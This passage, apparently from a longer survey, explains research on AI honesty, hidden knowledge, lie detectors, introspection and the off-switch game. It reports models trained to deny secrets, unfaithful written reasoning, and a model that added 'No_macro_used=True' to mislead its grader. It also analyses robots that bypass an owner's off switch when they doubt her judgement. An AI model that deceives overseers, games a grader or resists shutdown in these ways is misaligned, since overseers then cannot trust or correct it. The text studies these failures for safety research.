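An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess, even if the agent is unsure. An agent that gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25% is honest if it says "the sun is shining". Friedl and colleagues chose this definition because language models usually assert facts instead of listing probabilities.

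An example with two football referees shows how an honest answer can be false. The first relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time, and once they mislead him. He has an accurate view of how reliable they are, and nobody in his position could have done better. The second has linesmen who are always right, but he wrongly thinks someone has bribed them, so he overrules a correct call. Both referees are honest and both make a false call, the first because he lacks information and the second because his model of the world is wrong.

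### When honest answers are also true

The first main result is that the two definitions pick out the same answers under two conditions, which correspond to the two referees' problems. The agent's observations must be enough to settle the question, and the agent must be capable enough, meaning that it gets close to the highest possible reward and continues to do so when the environment changes.

The proof uses an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the paper. They showed that an agent that adapts nearly optimally to such changes must have a nearly accurate model of its environment. Suppose the observations establish that a piece of code is incorrect, so the probability of "incorrect" in the true model is 1. If the agent's probabilities are off by at most 0.2, it gives "incorrect" a probability of at least 0.8. As long as the error is below 0.5, the agent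 still considers the true answer the most likely, so its honest answer is also true.

The theorem covers almost all environments in which the best answers depend on how the world is and the agent's answer affects only its own reward. We can use it to work out which answers would be honest, but not whether a capable agent will give them. A highly capable agent that deceives people also has an accurate model of the world.

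The result makes it reasonable to try rewarding true answers. If the checker is never wrong, an agent that wants the reward does best by stating its best guess, even when its information is poor. This may not hold if the checker can be wrong.

### Errors that the agent can learn

The second result concerns an evaluator who makes *learnable* mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent can predict that the evaluator's verdict will differ from the truth. Suppose the engineer always overlooks time-zone errors. Given code with such an error, a capable agent's best guess about the code is "incorrect", but its best guess about the verdict is "correct", and it gets the reward only for matching the verdict. Friedl and colleagues prove that every agent that earns the highest possible reward in this training is dishonest. Such an agent is an *evaluation simulator*, their general term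 for the human simulator.

Random mistakes don't make training favour the simulator. If the engineer misjudges 5% of the code with no pattern to the errors, a truthful answer still matches the engineer's verdict 95% of the time, and the agent can't do better because it can't predict the errors. This refines the view of Christiano and colleagues, who wrote that any human mistake would have that effect.

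*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case of a mistake that a model can learn. Researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and people rated videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was grasping the ball and rewarded it.

Only agents that are optimal in training are guaranteed to be dishonest, and real models aren't necessarily optimal. In a 2023 experiment, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on faulty labels produced by weaker ones. The strong models copied some of the errors and avoided others.

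### Perfect feedback without a guarantee

The third result, the impossibility theorem, assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other code. The table shows how an honest agent with accurate beliefs and an evaluation simulator would each label three kinds of code.

| Code | Fact | Engineer's verdict | Honest agent | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
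| Simple and correct (in training) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug (in training) | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Subtle bug (after training) | Incorrect | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

The proof compares the goal of saying what is true with the goal of saying what the evaluator would say. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers are best for both goals, so an agent that always pursues the second goal gets a perfect score in training. It gives false answers only about code that the evaluator would misjudge. A training strategy that might output any agent with a perfect score might output this one, so it is not guaranteed to produce an honest agent.

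The theorem limits what developers can certify, and doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is. It applies to strategies that are *indifferent* between equally capable agents, and Friedl and colleagues define indifference partly in terms of what people know. A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, "for all the developers know", it may output either. Suppose some algorithm always produces the honest agent, but nobody has shown this. The strategy still counts as indifferent and the theorem still applies, so the developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent, although they will always get one. Reading the theorem as a claim that training must sometimes go wrong confuses this limit on certification with a fact about the algorithm.

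The paper's title and abstract suggest a broader result. The abstract states the theorem for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour, and leaves out the condition of indifference. The omission matters because a training algorithm can favour one of two agents that have the same score. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. If translating its own beliefs were reliably simpler for a model than simulating an evaluator, training could favour honesty even though the feedback did not. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible at first sight that direct translation is the most natural way to answer. They also tried to make training prefer it, but found counterexamples to the methods they tried. The 2026 theorem does not show that every such method must fail.

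It also leaves open whether any particular model is honest. A model produced by an indifferent strategy may still report its beliefs faithfully, and evidence from inside the model could show that it does. Tools that translate internal activity into text might provide such evidence. Friedl and colleagues suggest training models with feedback from methods that examine their internal workings.

### Assumptions about the agent's beliefs

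Friedl and colleagues assume that the true model and the agent's subjective model contain the same variables. This assumption would be false in the vault example. A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, whereas the predictor might represent what is at each point in space. An honest reporter would need to translate the predictor's description into the person's. That is easy here, because the reporter could look up where the diamond is and choose the matching option. Translation may be much harder for an AI whose concepts differ more from ours, and it isn't clear what an honest answer would be if nothing in the AI's model corresponds to the question.

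The assumption that the agent shares all the developers' concepts makes the impossibility theorem more worrying, because developers have no guarantee even then. It also limits the result that honest and truthful answers coincide, since an agent without the right concept may have no best guess to report.

A second assumption is that the agent is never mistaken about what it observes, which here means only its input. The agent in the vault can't be wrong about what the camera image looks like, but it can be wrong about whether the diamond is there. Language models can misread a long document, however, and the formalism excludes the case where a model does so and gives a false answer about the contents in good faith.

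This definition also ignores beliefs about one's own beliefs. An answer is honest if it matches the subjective model, whether or not the agent intends to deceive anyone. If the behaviour of the man who never dares to use a lift reveals his real belief, then by this definition he is dishonest when he says that lifts are safe, even though he sincerely thinks he believes it. An AI system could fail in the same way if it had no reliable access to its own beliefs.

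### Attempts to make honesty win

Several recent experiments test whether training or other methods can get a model to give true answers where human judgement is unreliable. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) examines two approaches. One is to train the model on easy questions and hope that it answers hard ones well, as in the vault. The other is to look for a consistent pattern in the model's responses or internal activity, without using any correct answers.

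In one test, a Llama 3.1 model had to identify the correct solution to maths problems. The researchers added to each prompt a character who agreed with a solution chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most of the methods tested by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2, so the larger drop was not just a reaction to any change in the text. In another test, the methods had to sort political statements into true and false. All but one type of method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than they matched whether the statements were true.

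These failures resemble the one in the theorem, because a method that seems to track truth may track someone's opinion instead. Canavan and colleagues could detect the failures only because they had the correct answers. On questions that nobody can check, such a failure could go unnoticed. The study did not cover methods that retrain the whole model, which might do better.

Harris and colleagues tried to use the tendency to simulate the evaluator. During training, they told the model how reliable its evaluator was. Afterwards, they told it that the evaluator could not be misled. A model that had learned to satisfy the evaluator described in the prompt should then tell the truth. The task was to check a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem, and the reward for wrongly agreeing with the user varied with the evaluator's stated suggestibility. Models trained with the descriptions had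 an average wrong-agreement rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without them. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. But the method did not reduce the tendency to agree in three of the nine training runs.

For part of the range of suggestibility used in training, the model received more reward for a truthful answer than for agreeing with a wrong one, so it had direct evidence that a stricter evaluator rewards the truth. The researchers could arrange this because they knew the answers to all the sums. For questions that no human can answer, a model might instead learn what people *think* a perfect evaluator would say.

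Lang and Forré propose correcting the feedback itself. In the robot example, a developer who knows that the raters believed the hand was grasping the ball can treat their approval as approval of grasping, and reward grasping from then on. They prove that, under certain conditions, such corrections can recover what the raters really value. The developer then needs a good account of what the raters believe. This is also hard to obtain, but it needn't be exact.

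Training a model to be honest about one subject might also make it more honest about others. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports that models trained to admit their factual errors became more willing to disclose hidden objectives, which they had been given in the prompt with instructions to keep them secret. The researchers warn that the result may not extend to objectives that a model acquires in training, which it might pursue without being able to describe them.

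### Experiments on hidden knowledge

Training a model to report what it knows matters only if it knows things it doesn't say. *Inside-Out* (2025) compares how well three language models rank possible answers to factual questions, judged by their outputs and by their internal activity. Measured knowledge was higher in every model when judged by internal activity, by a relative average of 40%. This is good evidence that the models contain the information, but it doesn't show that they rely on it, which Herrmann and Levinstein require of a belief.

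*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that developers had already trained to withhold information. Language models from Chinese developers often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or make false statements about them, but sometimes they answer correctly. The researchers asked each of 90 questions ten times and counted how many of more than 1,500 established facts appeared in the answers. One small Qwen model gave 26% of the facts. After further training on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73%. These examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have stored them.

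This result is encouraging because training for honesty on one subject led to more truthful answers on another, though the model did not necessarily become more honest. Training on ordinary chat data also increased the number of truthful answers, possibly because any further training weakens the censorship. None of the techniques removed all the false answers. The testers also knew the facts, so the test doesn't show what would happen on questions that nobody can check.

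A model that has stored both the official account and the accurate one might not believe either. Another experiment gives better evidence of belief. The researchers showed the censored models their own answers as if another model had written them, and the censored models identified the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model did. They seem to represent these statements as false even though they make them.

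Other researchers create the hidden knowledge themselves, so that they know what to look for. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One kind answered as if the user were a woman, or as if the user were a man, but said it didn't know the user's gender when asked directly. A second kind followed coded instructions, and a third gave hints about a secret word. The researchers then used a smaller model to look for each secret. With the best techniques, which used only the trained models' outputs, it succeeded more than 90% of the time for gender and for the coded instructions, but did much worse with the secret word.

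Techniques for reading internal activity also helped, but less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, so its activity at that moment may contain no trace of the secret. Similarly, inspecting a model's activity while it is lying may not reveal the belief that its statement contradicts.

The secrets may also not have been beliefs in the full sense. Cywiński and colleagues had checked that their gender models used the secret on new questions where the right answer depended on the user's gender, and the models did about as well as the original model did when it was told the gender. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested such models on less familiar tasks and found that the secret often had little influence. They also reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and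 found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs in question. A model can learn to make a false statement as a reflex, or come to believe it. In either case, a lie detector that finds no lie is right, but the researchers would count its result as an error.

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute then trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs appear in their written reasoning. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, one model reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine word endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasoned that it knew but should deny knowing, and then denied it. Because this belief affects an unrelated task, it is much more like Sally's belief about her marble than a memorised reply would be.

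The researchers compared four lie detectors on these models and on models that had only been prompted to lie. Three of the detectors used the models' internal activity or the probabilities of their answers. These three were typically 81% to 85% accurate on prompted lies (guessing gives 50%), but only 50% to 65% accurate on the 13 trained models. The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 82%. Cooney and colleagues note that this score partly reflects their method, because they had selected models whose beliefs were readable in the reasoning.

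Researchers can test a lie detector only on lies they have already confirmed, and confirming a lie requires evidence of what the model believes. Every such test is therefore limited to lies that some existing method can expose, and cannot include lies from a model that hides its beliefs from every available method.

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope, which they think remains plausible, is that detectors will help auditors find bad behaviour, even if the detectors respond to something that only tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that detectors will support claims such as "there is at least a 95% probability that this model does not believe it has that goal". Some safety arguments would depend on such claims, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from supporting them.

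## What a language model's reports about itself show

If an auditor asks a model whether it has a hidden goal, even an honest answer is useful only if the model has accurate information about its own goals. Research on *introspection* in language models examines whether a model's statements about itself depend on what is happening inside it or only resemble what people write about AI.

### Four claims behind one answer

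Suppose an AI system plans routes for a delivery company and says, "My goal is to save fuel." People might take this as support for any of four claims. Each row of the table gives one claim and a case where it is false, even though the system makes the statement and any claims in the rows above are true.

| Claim | How it can be false |
|---|---|
| The system has the goal | The developer trained it to say this sentence, but it always chooses the fastest route |
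| It believes it has the goal | It does save fuel, but it represents itself as aiming for speed and says the sentence only because its instructions require it |
| It says so because it has the goal | It took the belief from a brochure in its training data, and would say the same with any other goal |
| We can check that it has the goal | On every journey anyone has tested, the route that saves most fuel is also the fastest, and nobody can find the goal in the system's internal activity |

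Definitions of introspection usually require the third claim. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. The brochure case fails this test. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey (2025) gives a real example of the same failure. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it learned to say so in training and not because it has examined its own design.

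Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, adds two conditions. The internal state must affect the report by at least one route other than the model's earlier output, which anyone could read. The model must also represent the fact about itself before it puts that fact into words. This last condition is close to the second claim, that the model has a belief about itself.

To test a self-report, researchers need to know the right answer, but they rarely know what a model's goals are. Most experiments therefore test reports about simpler states, which researchers can create or measure.

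### Planting a thought

Lindsey's method, *concept injection*, creates the state that the model should report. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", Lindsey recorded a Claude model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials Lindsey added the pattern to the model's activity while it answered, and in control trials added nothing.

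With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials, none of the production models claimed to notice anything. Opus 4.1 reported the injection before it had written anything related to the concept, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own text. In one trial, Lindsey injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought about loudness or shouting. The patterns did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias towards agreement.

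These reports therefore sometimes depend on the state they describe. In this setting, a positive report is strong evidence of an injection, but a denial is weak evidence that there was none. If half of all trials contained an injection and every failed trial ended in a denial, 80 out of every 180 denials would be false. The result also depended on the question, since 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection when Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?"

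Another of Lindsey's experiments shows that a report can depend on the model's internal activity and still be false. Lindsey forced the model to answer a question with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the pattern for "bread" in the model's activity before the forced answer, the model was more likely to claim that it had intended the word, and it made up a reason. Its answer seems to have been based on its earlier activity, which is a sensible way to find out what it had intended, but Lindsey had tampered with that activity.

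### What the models detect

Other researchers have since found similar effects in open-weight models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and two other models. The Qwen model's probabilities for its possible answers reflected the injection, even though it usually answered that there had been none. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which Rivera and Africa trained models specifically for this task. Those models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms.

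Macar and colleagues found that the ability arises in post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. Suppressing the internal activity associated with refusing requests improved detection by about 50%. A model's denial may therefore reflect how developers trained it to answer rather than a lack of information about its own state.

What the models are detecting is less clear. Lederman and Mahowald found in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the injected concept. The models sometimes named a wrong concept instead.

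Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that in Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual in exactly the trials where someone had altered the model's activity. A model that could detect only that something was unusual would therefore have got the same score. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often classified these as injections, even after the researchers had explained the difference. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's models, because outsiders have no access to those models' internal activity.

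They also argue that accurate detection would not be enough to show introspection in a strong sense. A simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the model's activity exceeded some threshold might be accurate without representing anything about the model's own states.

That argument counts against the second claim in the table, but not against the third. A smoke alarm has no beliefs about smoke, but a household can still rely on it if it sounds when there is smoke and stays silent otherwise. An auditor could use a model's reports in the same way. The finding about unusual states is a bigger problem for an auditor looking for goals. A goal the model acquired in training is part of its normal activity, so a mechanism that responds only to anomalies might never detect it.

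### Reports that an outsider could match

An auditor learns nothing new from some accurate self-reports. Comsa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence and then estimate its own *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. The model could estimate it correctly, but Song and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that anyone could make the same inference from the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that when Song and colleagues asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

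Song and colleagues therefore propose a stricter definition. Introspection can be imperfect, but it must give more reliable information about the model's internal states than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Felix Binder and colleagues (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the first model's predictions were more accurate. It seems to have used information that the records did not contain.

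Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the first model may simply have worked out what it would answer and then described that answer. A person can predict that she would choose tea over coffee by imagining the choice, without learning why she prefers tea. Similarly, a model could predict which route it would choose without being able to report the goal behind that choice.

Other comparisons favour the outsider. According to the same survey, models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. Singh and colleagues also re-examined a test of whether models can report a conflict between what they learned in training and what a prompt tells them, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The test's designers had calculated the strength of each competing "belief" from the model's internal activity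 and sorted the results into three groups. After seeing 30 examples, the model had to predict the group for new cases.

Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time about the strength of the fact it had learned and 54% of the time about the strength of the false claim. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that scored 50% and 55% using only the model's initial representations of two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any further processing. The model may still have used its own beliefs, but it could have scored as well without them.

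Experiments that change a model's behaviour give better evidence. Singh and colleagues describe one in which Plunkett and colleagues trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different features of the options. The models then reported the weights accurately, which they could not have done from general knowledge because the weights were random.

Jan Betley and colleagues came closer to asking about goals in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained models to make risky economic decisions or to write insecure code, using data that never described the behaviour. The models could still describe it, and one trained on insecure code reported that its code was insecure. Some models could also report that they had a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, although they could not normally state the trigger.

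In these experiments, models trained differently also described themselves differently, so they were not just repeating a standard account of AI. But training may have produced both the behaviour and a separate, stored description of it. Later training could then change the behaviour without changing the description. Plunkett and colleagues accept that their models' reports may come from stored knowledge and not from observing their choices as they make them.

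### Written reasoning as a self-report

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts that biased them towards a particular answer, for example by making "A" the correct option in every worked example. The models' explanations usually gave other reasons and left out the bias.

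Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested newer models trained to reason at length. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one option. If a model gave the hinted answer only when the hint was present, they concluded that it had used the hint. In such cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

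The omissions were not necessarily lies, because a model may have no representation of the hint's influence. People also make up explanations for their behaviour when they don't know its causes. For an auditor, the result is similar to Lindsey's. A statement like "the professor suggested C" is good evidence that the hint mattered, but reasoning that doesn't mention a hint is poor evidence that the model ignored it.

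Written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. A model that works out more of its answer internally isn't necessarily less honest, but its written reasoning will contain less of the information an auditor needs.

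### Translating internal activity into text

Researchers can also translate a model's internal activity directly, without relying on the model's own account. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called oracles, to answer questions about another model's activity. The oracle receives that activity in place of some of the words in its prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this statement true?" During training, the researchers know the right answer because they know what text the other model was processing.

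Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models that Cywiński and colleagues had built. An oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. For the coded instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. An oracle doesn't depend on the model answering truthfully, so it can reveal things that the model has learned to deny.

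*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a difficulty in evaluating such tools. An oracle might reconstruct the surrounding text from the activity and then answer from that text. In that case, an auditor could learn as much by reading the transcript. The secret-word test largely avoids this problem because the word does not appear in the text.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that does not need known answers. One copy of the model writes a description of a piece of internal activity, and another copy tries to rebuild the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for a close match. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activity and 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

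Anthropic used these descriptions to audit its models before release. In one training task, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, which are shortcuts in code. It used one anyway and added a line that read "No_macro_used=True". It wrote no explanation, but the descriptions of its activity mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader.

The descriptions also contain many false details, such as quotations that are not in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But they could check only claims about the text, not claims about what the model believes, because the model's true belief is, in their words, "unobservable".

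The researchers looked for indirect evidence instead. If the descriptions reveal when a model believes it is being tested, they should mention testing more often in situations that look like tests. They did mention it more often in safety tests than in ordinary use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Of 50 ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged only two, both conversations about designing tests.

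Another experiment tested whether the model used the information in a description of its activity. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, this supports the view that the model relied on a belief about the reward.

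Even an accurate description can be hard to interpret. In one test, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, although it had been instructed to report results accurately. Deception appeared in the descriptions only at the point where the model wrote its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive anyone. Someone reading the same descriptions without the timing could have concluded that it had planned to.

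Anthropic uses such tools in the monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the results above help to explain why. An auditor can treat a description as a lead and confirm it by other means. For example, when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. But a primary defence must also be reliable when it finds nothing, and nobody knows how often the descriptions leave out a belief that matters.

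### What "I am aligned" is evidence of

An *aligned* model pursues the goals that people intend it to have, including in situations that nobody has tested. If a model says "I am aligned" and believes it, it is not knowingly hiding other goals, but it may still have them without knowing it.

A model's sincere belief that it is aligned is stronger evidence of alignment when fewer misaligned models share that belief. For example, suppose that 80 of 100 models are aligned and believe that they are. If 18 of the 20 misaligned models also believe they are aligned, perhaps because all 100 learned the same description of themselves, then 80 of the 98 models with the belief are aligned. Learning that a model has the belief raises the probability that it is aligned from 80% to only 82%. If only 2 of the misaligned models have the belief, the probability rises to 98%.

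Nobody has measured this proportion for alignment in general. The experiments by Betley and colleagues are encouraging, because some models could describe their own bad habits. But the researchers had deliberately trained those habits into the models and knew what to ask about. A developer asking about alignment wants to know about goals that nobody intended, and those may be harder for the model to recognise.

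It is also unusually hard for a model to know whether it is aligned. A model might answer "Do you believe that Paris is the capital of France?" just by considering whether Paris is the capital, which is how Tarnowski thinks people answer such questions. It can't answer "Are you aligned?" this way, because the answer depends on what it would do in unfamiliar situations and on what people want.

Even an AI system with perfect introspection could be wrong about whether it is aligned. Suppose the route planner's goal is to deliver parcels as fast as possible, and it wrongly believes that the company wants speed even if drivers have to break the speed limit. It could know its goal exactly, compare that goal with what it thinks the company wants, and sincerely report that it is aligned. Introspection would not correct this mistake, because the mistake is about what the company wants.

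A specific admission can be more useful than a general assurance such as "I am aligned", because it gives the company a particular behavior to test. If the planner outputs "I would choose a route that requires speeding", the company can give it such a choice and see what it does. The admission might be false, since models' training data also includes fiction about rogue machines, but then the company would lose only the time spent on the test.

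## The proof that an uncertain robot will let itself be switched off

A system that wrongly thinks it knows what people want has a reason to stop them from switching it off. The route planner that favours speed, for example, can't deliver the parcels while it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed to remedy this by making the machine unsure of what people want. They proved that under certain conditions an uncertain robot has an incentive to leave its off switch alone. Their co-author Stuart Russell has since presented the result as a step towards "provably beneficial" AI.

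### The game and the theorem

A household robot is considering whether to throw out a box of old papers. Its only goal is to do what is best for its owner. Throwing out the papers is worth +10 to her if they are clutter and −10 if she treasures them, and the robot gives these possibilities probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. It has three options:

- *Act*: it throws out the papers without asking, bypassing the off switch if necessary. The expected value, which is the average weighted by probability, is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
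- *Switch itself off*: nothing happens, and the value is 0.
- *Defer*: it announces its plan and waits. The owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If she always makes the choice that is better for her, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring is best because the owner's decision keeps the good outcome and replaces the bad one with 0. In general, if *U* is the value of the action to the owner, acting yields *U*, switching off yields 0, and deferring to a perfect judge yields whichever is larger. Deferring is therefore never worse than the other options, whatever probabilities the robot starts with, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* might be positive and might be negative. Even a robot that is 99% sure the papers are clutter expects 9.9 from deferring and 9.8 from acting.

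This works only because the owner's choice depends on what the papers are worth to her. If she pressed the switch half the time at random, deferring would yield 1, and the robot would do better to act.

### When the robot underrates its owner

Now suppose the robot believes that the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether or not the papers are clutter. Deferring then yields 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10, which is 6 − 10*e*. Acting still yields 2, so the robot prefers to act once *e* exceeds 0.4, which is also the probability it assigns to acting being a mistake. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers only if it thinks the owner is less likely to be wrong than it is.

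Suppose that the owner never errs but the robot believes she errs 45% of the time. It values deferring at 1.5, so it throws out the papers. If it had asked and she had said no, it would have lowered its probability that they are clutter only from 60% to 55%. The theorem is still true, even though the robot has bypassed an owner who is always right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the theorem's condition as a fact about the human, that she "follows a rational policy". But the robot can calculate only with the policy it expects her to follow. The model assumes that the robot knows her policy, so the wording causes no error there. Outside the model, her actual policy can differ from the one the robot expects. The theorem then covers every robot that *believes* its owner is a perfect judge, whatever it believes about the papers, and it concerns what such a robot expects to gain. To know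 whether an actual owner will be able to switch off an actual robot, a reader also needs evidence that the robot's beliefs about her are accurate.

The table shows what can happen if the robot's probabilities for the papers are right but its view of the owner may be wrong.

| Owner's error rate, as the robot believes | Owner's true error rate | Robot's choice | True expected value of that choice | True expected value of the alternative |
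|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Defer | 6 | 2 |
| 45% | 0 | Act | 2 | 6 |
| 0 | 45% | Defer | 1.5 | 2 |
| 45% | 45% | Act | 2 | 1.5 |

In the third row, the robot lets its owner switch it off, but she would have been better off, on average, if it had not asked. A system is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that neither corrigibility nor benefit to people implies the other.

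Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analysed owners who err. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. In their more realistic model, people rarely make costly mistakes, and the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is *σ*²*r* − |*μ*|*c*, where *r* measures how strongly the human's approval depends on the value of the action, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty about *U* favours deferring, while poorer human judgement counts against it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief about *U* and any pattern of human error, and reduces the robot's choice to five statistics.

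Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that greatly underestimates how much it knows will ask about everything and be of little use. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

### A small chance of error can be enough

The 40% threshold depends on the stakes and can be much lower. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) discusses a robot, Rob, that may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking has an expected value of 40. If Alice always judged correctly, asking her first would raise that to only 40.5, because she would rarely object and a bad booking would do her little harm. Rob therefore books without asking if it thinks there is more than about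 a 1.2% chance that her answer will lead it wrong, either because it misunderstands her or because she is deceiving herself.

Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that free information never makes a rational agent's expected results worse. But a robot that defers must also obey the answer it gets. At an error rate of 2%, Rob would gladly listen to Alice but would book the hotel whatever she said. An agent can even have good reason to avoid free information if it suspects it may process it badly, and in complicated cases exact updating is too demanding for any computer.

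Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably ignore an unreliable signal if Rob's initial probabilities are reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers the task of writing down human preferences correctly. Now they must get the robot's initial beliefs about those preferences right, which Neth expects to be equally hard.

### What "provably beneficial" covers

Stuart Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* bases the approach on three principles. The machine's purpose is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from people's choices. Russell claims that such designs are provably beneficial in simple cases, but the guarantee depends on assumptions he calls "reasonable (if not strictly true)".

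The condition is easy to leave out. In slides for a talk, Russell (2019) lists the theorem about the robot's incentive and then "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial", without stating any assumptions. His later slides contain the same line. A speaker can state the assumptions aloud, but someone who sees only the slides could take this for a result about robots in general. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* is more careful, giving the result about benefit only "under certain assumptions" about the robot's *prior*, the probabilities it assigns to human preferences before seeing any evidence.

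Neth thinks any proof of this kind faces a dilemma. Strong assumptions give interesting guarantees but may not hold for real systems, while weak assumptions hold for more systems but prove little. He leaves open whether someone will find assumptions in between. He also rejects the reply that failures to defer will be rare, arguing that people often send misleading signals about what they want and that a single failure could be irreversible.

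### Errors in the robot's model

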